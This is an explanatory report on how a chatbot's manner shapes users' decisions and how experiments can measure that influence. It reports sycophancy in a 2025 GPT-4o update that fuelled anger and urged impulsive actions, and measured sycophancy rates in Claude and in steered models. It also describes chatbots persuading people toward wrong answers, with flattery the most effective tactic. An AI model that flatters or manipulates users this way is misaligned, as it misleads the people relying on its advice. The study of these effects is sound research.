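# How a chatbot's manner affects users' judgement: testing framing, tone, authority, uncertainty, responsiveness and guidance

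## The six properties and how a chatbot comes to have them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn how to write replies from large amounts of text. People use them to write code and essays, and also to ask what to do about a job offer, a rash or a marriage. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. The content of that advice is what the chatbot recommends, and its manner is how the chatbot speaks while recommending it. Manner can change what a user decides even when the recommendation stays the same. Six properties make up most of a chatbot's manner: framing, tone, perceived authority, expressed uncertainty, responsiveness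 and conversational guidance.

### One request, six pairs of replies

Suppose a user writes: "I have a permanent job at the council and it bores me. I want to leave and open a bike repair shop. My partner is worried about the mortgage. Should I quit?" Every reply below recommends keeping the job for six months and opening the shop at weekends. The two replies in each row differ mainly in the property named on the left.

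| Property | One reply | Another reply |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. That protects your salary and your pension." | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. That gives the shop a trial run, paid for by your salary." |
| Tone | "I'd love to see this work out for you! Keep the job for six months, though, and open at weekends." | "Don't quit. Keep the job for six months and open at weekends." |
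| Perceived authority | "Our careers team built this service on 20 years of casework. Keep the job for six months and open at weekends." | "I'm a general chatbot, not a careers adviser. Keep the job for six months and open at weekends." |
| Expressed uncertainty | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. I'm certain that's right." | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. I'd put the chance that this is the better choice at 65%." |
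| Responsiveness | "You're bored, and your partner is worried about the mortgage. Both count. Keep the job for six months and open at weekends." | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends." |
| Conversational guidance | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. What would the shop have to earn by then for you to leave?" | "Keep the job for six months and open at weekends. Send me your monthly costs and I'll write the plan." |

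*Framing* is which facts, values and options a reply presents, and how it describes the user's situation. Both framing replies are accurate, but a user who sees the six months as protection may feel quite differently in month seven from one who sees them as a trial. *Tone* is the attitude a reply's wording conveys, such as warmth, neutrality or bluntness.

*Perceived authority* is how far the user thinks the chatbot is entitled to be believed or obeyed on the matter. Because this is the user's belief, a developer can only supply cues for it, such as the careers team in the table. The idea comes from research on persuasion between people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of that work as showing that a message persuades more when its source seems expert, likeable and trustworthy.

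*Expressed uncertainty* is what a reply conveys, in words or numbers, about how likely it is to be wrong. *Responsiveness* is how far the user feels understood, valued and attended to by the chatbot. Like authority, it depends on the user's reaction, and some users will find it mechanical when the chatbot repeats their worries back to them. *Conversational guidance* is how the chatbot directs the exchange through questions, suggestions, next steps and closings. The question about earnings lets the user set the threshold for leaving, whereas the request for monthly costs shifts the planning to the chatbot.

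In real replies, a single statement can involve more than one of the properties in the table. "That's a brave plan" is warm in tone, but it also frames resignation as courage when "risk" would fit just as well. The 65% estimate states uncertainty and makes the chatbot sound less authoritative. Repeating the partner's worry shows attention, and it also makes the user think more about the mortgage.

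OpenAI's illustration of a warmth setting has the same problem. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, shows two sample answers with tips for a job interview. The warmer answer opens with "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practice out loud and curiosity about the team. The cooler answer has no encouragement, but it recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance, which the warmer one doesn't mention. OpenAI describes the cooler setting as keeping the same length and completeness. Yet two people who followed these answers would prepare differently, and if one did better, nobody could tell whether the warmth or the extra advice was responsible.

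### Advice, coaching and company

Whether a chatbot's manner is good for the user depends on what the user came for. An *advisory chatbot* helps a person make decisions, for example about health, money, career or relationships. A *coaching chatbot* helps a person set and pursue their own goals over several conversations. A *companion chatbot* provides company or emotional support, whether or not it was built to.

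The offer to write the whole plan for the bike shop helps someone who wants a decision by Friday, but someone who asked for coaching to get better at running their own affairs would lose the practice they came for. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. A user who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if the user has said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of help.

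Warmth raises a similar difficulty. A chatbot that listens kindly and does not argue may be just what a lonely person needs, but the same manner may lead someone seeking advice on a shaky business plan to think the plan is sound.

General-purpose chatbots serve all three uses, often within one conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a million conversations sampled from March and April 2026, people sought personal guidance, meaning they asked what they themselves should do. About a quarter of these conversations concerned work and careers. Chatbots also give advice when nobody asks for it, so labelling a product a "companion" does not stop it from advising people. Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which a control group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. Two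 to three weeks later, 59.5% of that group reported having followed advice from the chat, compared with 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships. These figures are self-reported, and advice about a hobby is presumably easy to follow.

### Training, and how it can produce flattery

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Developers start with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure correctness and safety, while others measure whether users like the answer. If users reward flattery, the model can therefore learn to flatter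 even if nobody intended it.

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user more than the facts or a fair judgement warrant, and in this case it included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before release, the update scored well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Only some expert testers had said that the model felt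 slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression.

Sycophancy is not a separate property of manner, because a chatbot can flatter through its tone, framing or show of certainty, and can also change the recommendation itself to please the user. Anthropic's study of guidance conversations includes an example similar to the bike shop, in which a chatbot tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back on Claude's first answer and 9% when they did not. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the classifier was itself a Claude model and staff checked only a small subset of its grades by hand.

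### Written specifications and system prompts

Developers also write down the manner they want. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Spec treats tone and truthfulness. Tone is a default that the model may adjust to the context without being asked. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. This scheme works only if a model can change its tone without changing its account of the facts, which has to be tested by experiment.

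In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith rule out framing that creates false impressions through selective emphasis, but they let compassion guide what Claude chooses to stress. In their example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply claim that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. Framing is hard to grade because reasonable people could disagree about when the emphasis in such a reply becomes misleading.

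A specification describes how a developer intends a model to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec. This is partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model may apply what it learned to new cases in unintended ways. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published guidelines, gives an example relevant to expressed uncertainty. Under a rule to be "rationally optimistic", GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement.

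Developers also shape these properties through the system prompt, a block of instructions they place before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes its own, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) touches on most of the six properties. Anthropic asks for a warm tone that still lets Claude push back. On legal and financial questions, Claude should give facts instead of confident recommendations and note that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser. Caveats should be brief. On painful subjects, Claude should avoid reflective listening that amplifies distress, and when a user is ready to leave, it should not try to draw out another message.

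A system prompt can change a chatbot's manner within hours. OpenAI used one on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce the sycophancy, before it restored the older model. The prompts also change often. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 text. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other software reaches the model. Researchers who test Claude through the API may therefore be testing a manner that users of the app never encounter.

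Companies that build products on a model write their own prompts, so two products that share a model can sound very different. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* shows companies how to set tone, level of detail and decision-making style in these prompts, and Anthropic lets them give Claude a different name and personality.

### Settings, memory and personalisation

Users also have some control over these properties. ChatGPT offers a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says on its help page for these personalities that they guide only how ChatGPT communicates. But it describes Friendly as bringing out trade-offs and sometimes asking a clarifying question, and Candid as calling out risks and gaps, so both personalities alter framing or conversational guidance as well as tone.

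The sample answers even reach different conclusions. In one prompt, a user says that someone read their message an hour ago and has not replied, and asks whether they are overthinking. The Friendly, Professional and Candid answers all amount to "probably yes". The Efficient answer is that nothing can be concluded without more data. A test of tone that compared Friendly with Efficient would therefore vary the advice as well.

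ChatGPT can also save facts and preferences from earlier chats, and a saved preference for serious replies may weaken or override the chosen personality. This is one form of *personalisation*, which means adapting a reply's style or arguments to information the system has about the user. A chatbot personalises its style when it drops the jokes because a user dislikes them, and its argument when it brings up the mortgage because the partner's worry is saved in its memory. Personalising the argument seems more likely to affect the decision.

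Luettgau and colleagues tested personalisation by giving GPT-4o access to some participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers. Reported advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, although the chatbot made no more suggestions relative to the length of the conversation. The effect is small, and the study cannot separate style from argument because the model could use the details for either. Memory may also increase sycophancy. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

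### The judge and the adviser

Most experiments on manner borrow their design from older research on advice between people. A participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone, then hears from an adviser and answers again. The experimenter compares the two answers to see how much the advice changed the judge's answer, and several formulas turn that change into a score. To study manner, the experimenter keeps the advice the same, randomly assigns judges to, for example, a warm or a blunt adviser, and compares how much the two groups change their answers.

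In an older study, *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

Jones and colleagues adapted the design to chatbots. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again. In the main experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Participants who never learned the correct answers came round to a consistently wrong chatbot's answer 48% of the time. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard. Average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47%, about what guessing would give. People who know so little about a question may be easier to persuade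 than they would be about their own careers.

A conversation also gives a chatbot more opportunities to influence users through its manner than the single number or short text that advisers supplied in much of the earlier research. In the same study, chatbots that could discuss a question persuaded people substantially more often than a one-line hint naming an answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

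The design fits some decisions better than others. A physics question has a correct answer, so the experimenter can tell whether the judge was right to change their answer. The question about the council job has no correct answer, and the user may not have a settled opinion before the conversation starts. An experimenter can still measure how far the user shifts towards staying or leaving, but it is harder to establish whether the shift helped the user. Even finding out whether the user acted on the advice may require a follow-up weeks later, like the one in the UK trial.

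## Choosing what to measure in the user's judgement

Before testing whether a chatbot's manner helps or harms people's judgement, a tester has to decide which changes in the user count as help and which as harm. Someone who changes their mind after a conversation may have corrected a mistake or made one. How well a tester can tell which happened depends on the task. Some questions have a known right answer, while others, such as which of three decent pension funds to choose, have several defensible answers. The results of a personal decision like the one about the bike shop appear only months or years later.

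### Questions with a right answer

Most experiments on reliance use questions of this kind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, on tasks such as classifying birds, approving loans and judging hotel reviews. Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. The field has not settled on a standard set of measures. These are the most useful ones for testing manner:

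| Measure | Formula | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers | the advice |
| Accuracy when the advice is right | correct final answers after right advice ÷ questions with right advice | the right answer |
| Accuracy when the advice is wrong | correct final answers after wrong advice ÷ questions with wrong advice | the right answer |
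| Over-reliance | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ questions with wrong advice | the right answer |
| Under-reliance | final answers that differ from right advice ÷ questions with right advice | the right answer |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advised answer ÷ initial answers that differ from the advice | the user's initial answer |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) | the user's initial estimate |
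| Change in confidence | final confidence − initial confidence | the user's initial confidence |

Agreement is the easiest of these to collect, but on its own it reveals little about whether users decided well. Suppose, as an invented example, that people answer two-option questions with help from either a plain chatbot or a warm one. They follow the plain chatbot 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. For the warm chatbot the figures are 88% and 55%. Warmth therefore cuts under-reliance from 20% to 12% and raises over-reliance from 40% to 55%. On a two-option question, anyone who rejects wrong advice picks the right answer, so overall accuracy is

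accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is how often users follow right advice and b is how often they follow wrong advice. If 90% of the advice is right, users of the plain chatbot score 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 78%. Users of the warm one score 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 83.7%. With less accurate advice, the ranking changes:

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, warm | Agreement, plain | Agreement, warm |
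|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 83.7% | 76% | 84.7% |
| 65% | 73% | 73% | 66% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 66.5% | 60% | 71.5% |

Users agree more with the warm chatbot in every row, even where it makes them less accurate. Warmth adds 8 correct answers for every 100 pieces of right advice and 15 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is right and all errors are equally bad, the two effects cancel out when 0.08p = 0.15(1 − p), at a p of about 65%. If accepting wrong advice about a drug dose does three times as much damage as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises to about 85%.

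Whether a manner seems to help or harm users' judgement thus depends on how often the chatbot was right in the test. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. That is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but a manner that looks harmful when the chatbot is right half the time might help people whose chatbot is right 90% of the time. If testers report a and b separately, readers can put in their own value of p. The result will still be approximate, because users who discover that a chatbot is often wrong will probably follow it less.

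Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer alone. Suppose users without a chatbot choose the wrong option 40% of the time. Then the plain chatbot may not have influenced any of the 40% who agree with its wrong advice, while the warm chatbot has led a further 15 in every 100 to the wrong answer. To measure a chatbot's influence, the tester needs a group that gets no advice, or an initial answer from each user. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for initial answers. But few people write down an answer before opening a chatbot, and doing so may make them think harder or cling to what they wrote.

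Researchers who have users' initial answers can also calculate over-reliance in other ways, with very different results. For example, users might see 100 questions on which the warm chatbot is wrong, start with the wrong answer on 40, and switch from the right answer to the wrong one on another 15. Over-reliance is then 55% by the definition in the table. If researchers count only the 60 questions on which users started out right, it is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis divide the same 15 by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the chatbot was right and the user wrong. If the session also contains 100 questions with right advice, and users start out wrong on 40 of those, the result is 15%. Anyone comparing over-reliance across studies has to check the denominators first.

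When a question has more than two options, rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer. In the trial by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six factual questions with four options each, and could check the chatbot's answers on the web. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for a warm version as for a neutral one. Yet accuracy on those questions was not detectably lower with the warm version. Perhaps some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong one, or the trial was too small to show the difference.

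Researchers also disagree about what users should do with advice. The usual standard for "appropriate reliance" is to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard leads to contradictions. In the example, the advice is right 90% of the time, so someone who always followed it would score 90%, more than users of either chatbot do. That suggests both groups follow the advice too little. By the usual standard, though, they also over-rely whenever they accept wrong advice, even if they had no way of knowing it was wrong.

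Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is essentially the switch fraction. They compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the users' shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose users score 77%, and the ideal decision-maker would score 85%, or 83% if they had to accept advice as often as the users do. Reliance loss is then two points (85 − 83) and discrimination loss is six (83 − 77). (Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining human and AI could add to the better of the two alone.) A commanding manner might mainly change reliance loss, by making people accept more advice of every kind, while a manner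 that makes weak and strong advice sound alike would add to discrimination loss.

With questions of this kind, a tester can establish whether a manner made people more accurate, given an adviser of a certain quality. It is less clear whether the result applies to advice people care about. Participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, in 20 of the 22 studies, and half of the studies acknowledged that it was a limitation to use lay participants and tasks unrelated to their expertise or interests.

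### Choices with several defensible answers

Where reasonable people could choose differently, a tester can still measure influence with the switch fraction, the weight of advice and the change in confidence, because none of them requires a right answer. But the tester has no answer key to show whether the influence did any good.

The weight of advice suits numerical choices. Suppose someone plans to put £5,000 of savings into the bike shop, the chatbot suggests £15,000, and they settle on £9,000. The weight is (9,000 − 5,000) ÷ (15,000 − 5,000) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Yaniv's finding that people favour their own opinions corresponds to a weight below 0.5. The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice and can give extreme values when the two are close, so the tester should decide beforehand how to handle such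 cases. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, and that version would give this user a weight of 2.5.

Researchers should measure confidence in the same option before and after the conversation. If the chatbot argued for leaving a job, they should measure the user's confidence in leaving. For someone who was 70% sure of staying before the conversation and is 60% sure of leaving after it, that confidence has risen from 30% to 60%. Comparing the 70% with the 60% would make this look like a 10-point loss of confidence. Researchers usually use *persuasion* to mean a shift of this sort, towards the position the chatbot argues for.

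Measures of persuasion and reliance can give different results in the same experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city's flood-barrier project, for which experts recommended a risk budget. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and the participants answered again. When the assistant did not tailor its explanations to people's backgrounds, confidence fell about 7 points less with a warm style than with a neutral one. But with every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it, and the researchers detected no effect of style on these decisions.

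Warmth weakened this assistant's influence on users' confidence but had no detectable effect on their decisions, so a tester's conclusion would have depended on which of the two they measured. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a few points of confidence may be too little to change a yes-or-no decision. A binary answer also gives less information than a 100-point scale, so a trial of this size could miss a modest difference in decisions. The trial also doesn't show exactly how much of the switching the assistant caused, since no group answered twice without it. But only 9.5% of those who began by rejecting the budget switched the other way, so simple indecision is an unlikely explanation.

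Varying the chatbot's recommendation also helps. If it always argues for leaving the job, users may come to favour leaving merely because they have thought about it for longer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) guarded against this in a stock-ranking trial by rotating the chatbot's recommendation through every possible order.

The switch fraction cannot detect one common form of sycophancy. If a user already wants to quit and the chatbot tells them that quitting sounds right, there is no disagreement, so there is nothing to count. The user may still become surer or act sooner. To check for this, a tester could measure users' confidence in quitting before and after the conversation, and compare them with others who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

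None of these measures shows whether users chose well. A tester could ask people beforehand how much they value security or independence, then check whether their final choice fits those values. But a good conversation may change what people value, so a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean they chose badly.

### Personal decisions whose results appear later

One person's outcome is weak evidence of how good their decision was. In a year, the bike shop's owner will know whether it pays the mortgage, but a sound plan can fail because a rival opens across the road, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared at the council. Random assignment helps because, with enough users, such luck should be similar among those who talked to a warm chatbot and those who talked to a plain one.

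The number of users needed may be very large, because manner affects the result mainly through the user's decision. Suppose a warm manner raises the share of users who quit from 30% to 40%, and quitting lowers a person's chance of being financially secure a year later by 20 percentage points. The share who are secure would then differ between the two groups by only 2 points. If about half of users are secure, a tester would need roughly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. People also drop out of long studies, and those whose shops have failed may be less willing to answer a survey about the business.

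A more practical approach is to measure the steps in between: what people intend at the end of the conversation, and what they have done some weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they had followed the advice. Such a test can show that a chatbot's manner changed what people did, or at least what they reported doing, but not that it left them better or worse off. Asking about regret doesn't reliably show this either, because regret also depends on luck, and a chatbot that flattered someone into quitting may also have made them feel good about it. There is little earlier research to build on. Raees and Papangelis found that studies mostly measured reliance in one-off interactions and rarely followed how it developed.

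Testers can sometimes observe an action directly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave participants the chance to sign real petitions. In their first study, people who had talked to an AI arguing for a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had discussed a neutral topic. The conversations also shifted attitudes, but their effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Signing a petition takes much less commitment than resigning from a job, so the gap between opinion and action may be wider for personal decisions.

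### Ratings of trust, liking and helpfulness

Users' ratings of whether they trusted a chatbot, liked it or found it helpful cannot stand in for measurements of their decisions, although they are much easier to collect. Either can change without the other. In the stock-ranking trial by Rahman and colleagues, tailored arguments changed people's decisions without detectably changing their ratings of the chatbot. The same researchers cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, although the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. They also cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues of interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice, in which the versions that reduced over-reliance most received the worst ratings. A developer who chose by ratings would have rejected the versions that worked best against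 over-reliance.

Users' trust may correlate with following advice without showing whether following it was wise. In the factual-question trial, people who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to agree with the one they used. They were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because it was right half the time, the two effects cancelled out, and trust had no detectable relation to overall accuracy. If the chatbot had been right more often, people with more trust would have been more accurate overall, which would have looked like better judgement.

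Trust also has more than one component. In the flood-barrier trial, Yazan and colleagues asked separately about trust in the assistant's competence and about emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable people feel relying on it. Participants who trusted its competence more shifted further towards its position, while those with more emotional trust shifted less. A single trust score could have hidden both patterns. Participants who reported knowing more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

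Researchers often ask about trust after the decision to try to explain why a manner worked. If users of a warm chatbot both trust it more and follow it more, warmth may have increased their trust, which then led to reliance. But the decision could also affect the trust rating. Someone who has just rejected the experts' budget may rate the assistant as trustworthy because they would rather not think they were misled. A general tendency to agree could also raise both trust and reliance. Yazan and colleagues accept that their trust ratings, which they collected after the decision, cannot establish a mechanism. The same caution applies to their factual-question trial, where they also collected trust ratings at the end.

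Asking about trust before the decision would rule out the reverse explanation but not a shared cause, and the question might make users more wary. A stronger test would change trust directly, for instance by showing a random half of users the chatbot's record of right and wrong answers, and then compare the two halves' decisions. This test also has a weakness, because the record gives users information as well as a reason to trust.

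For some purposes, a user's rating is the right outcome to measure. Users are the best source on how responsive a chatbot felt, how much authority they thought it had, whether they feel less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, and whether they found its reply hurtful when they were grieving. Behaviour would be a poor substitute. Someone may talk to a chatbot for hours because it comforts them, because they find it hard to stop or because they have nobody else, and Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust. Confidence is also self-reported, but testers need it to calculate *calibration*, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right.

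The rating still has to measure what the claim is about. High liking scores support a claim that users enjoy a chatbot's tone, but not a claim that its advice helped them. A developer who claims that a companion chatbot eases loneliness should ask users about loneliness and ask again some weeks later, when the pleasure of the conversation has worn off.

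## Changing one property while the advice stays the same

To find out how warmth affects a user's decision, a tester needs two chatbots that differ in warmth and in nothing else. As OpenAI's sample interview answers showed, the advice easily changes along with the tone. Testers have five main ways to produce the two versions:

| Method | Does the advice stay the same? | Is the conversation natural? | How it tends to fail |
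|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a fixed answer | Yes, if people check each pair | No, users cannot reply | The rewrite changes length, grammar or emphasis too |
| Change the system prompt | Only if the tester also scripts the arguments | Yes | The style fades, or users talk the chatbot out of it |
| Retrain the model | Often not | Yes | Other behaviour changes along with the manner |
| Adjust the model's activations | Often not | Yes, at moderate strengths | Other behaviour changes, and replies can lose coherence at high strengths |
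| Change the label on the source | Yes, for a fixed answer | Yes | The label gives users information as well as an impression |

### Rewriting a fixed answer

Researchers can control content most tightly by swapping a few words in a finished text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of a model's explanations of its moral judgements. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely", and the confident one "definitely". The researchers checked that the swaps had not changed the length. Each of 800 participants read one explanation, said whether its reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Even this method changes the content slightly, because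 "definitely" makes a stronger claim than "likely", but the judgement and the reasons for it stay the same.

Changing an answer's warmth or framing usually takes more than swapping a word, so testers often ask a language model to rewrite the whole answer. The model may then make unrequested changes. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to alter a single attribute of a text. Telling the model to avoid such changes helps only partly. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced stylistic changes by about a third.

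Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice. The tester has the model make a plain answer warm, then make that warm answer plain again, and compares the two rewrites. Any typos in the original should be gone from both. The method works only if the model makes similar accidental changes in each rewrite. If it adds 20 words when making an answer warmer and removes 20 when making one plainer, the two rewrites will still differ in length. Reber and colleagues designed the method for reward models, the programs that score replies during training, but a tester could prepare texts for human readers in the same way.

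*Compared to What?* (2026), which also concerns experiments on models, suggests measuring how much a harmless rewording changes the result and checking whether the targeted change alters it more. In a trial with people, this would mean adding a group who read a reworded but still plain answer. Writing several warm versions also helps, because an effect that appears with only one may come from a particular phrase.

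More than one person should check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewrites, including some in a more cautious tone, seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but they disagreed about which ones did.

The main limitation of a fixed answer is that users can't reply to it. Most of the persuasion studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used one-off tasks, such as rating a single message, so they provide little evidence about users who object, change the subject or ask for reassurance.

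### Changing the model or its instructions

A system prompt that asks for warmth allows a real conversation, but the model writes each reply afresh, so the replies may differ in facts as well as wording. The requested style can also fade. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, replayed 100 scripts of user messages, each 100 turns long, on three models. A prompt for a cold style initially lowered the models' scores for empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points on a 7-point scale. Late in the conversations, the gap between the cold and default styles, averaged over empathy and human-likeness, had shrunk by 15% to 28%. The gap between the sarcastic and default styles shrank by about 60% on two models and hardly at all on the third. Both styles faded faster in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

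These were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may keep to a style better. Fading also matters less in a ten-minute trial than in weeks of coaching. Still, a tester who checks only the opening replies could overestimate how much the two chatbots differed. The comparison chatbot may change too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models without a system prompt moved away from their usual assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but only slightly in coding and writing.

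Users can also ask for a different style. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, simulated users who told the chatbot halfway through to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour. If real participants made such requests, some would in effect get the manner meant for another experimental group.

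Retraining a model to change its manner avoids relying on an instruction, but it can also change the advice. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's activations, the long lists of numbers with which it represents text internally. They trained a *steering vector*, another list of numbers, and added it to the activations at one layer of the model. Multiplying the vector by a larger number made the chatbot friendlier, and multiplying it by a negative number made it more distant. This let the researchers compare five levels of friendliness in a month-long trial. When simulated users asked for another style, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points, although this test used stronger steering than the trial did.

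Within the range used in the trial, most scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of the original model's. Sycophancy, however, rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested to 88.6% at the friendliest. A user of the friendlier chatbot would therefore get more agreement as well as more warmth, and either could change a decision. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, but outside researchers don't have that access to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

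Changing the label on a fixed answer doesn't change its wording, so labels suit experiments on perceived authority, in which some users are told that the advice came from a careers team and others that it came from a general chatbot. Labels are of little use for testing the other properties. A label can also be a good reason to follow advice, if careers teams really are right more often. In a live conversation, the advice itself may differ between the groups, because people are likely to ask a careers team different questions.

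### Checking that the property changed

Testers usually include a *manipulation check*, which measures whether participants noticed the property the experimenters varied. In a trial of tone, they might ask how warm the chatbot seemed. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, objects that such ratings cannot establish whether the messages differed. One message can be longer than another even if readers fail to notice. O'Keefe would define the property by features of the text, and use the ratings to measure the psychological state through which the text may affect readers.

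Testers need to read the chatbot's conversation logs. They can count the greetings, hedges and closing questions that participants received, which may differ from what the system prompt requested. Participants also need to rate how authoritative and responsive the chatbot seemed. If the advice is labelled as coming from a careers team but nobody believes it, the trial has changed the label without changing perceived authority.

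Changing one property can also change how users rate another. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people used a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, yet they rated the friendlier versions about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale for seeming to remember them.

### The flood-budget trial

Yazan and colleagues used a system prompt and a script to have an assistant dispute experts' advice on a flood budget. They gave the assistant a fixed set of counterarguments and a template for its answers: one sentence in reply, three bullet points, and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. The warm version added emojis and praise such as "Great question". Another version made the same points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A third combined the warmth with the analogies, and a plain version had neither. The researchers randomly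 assigned 100 to 103 people to each version.

Participants received questions to ask the assistant and could add their own. This kept the conversations similar, though people with a real problem would rarely start with someone else's questions.

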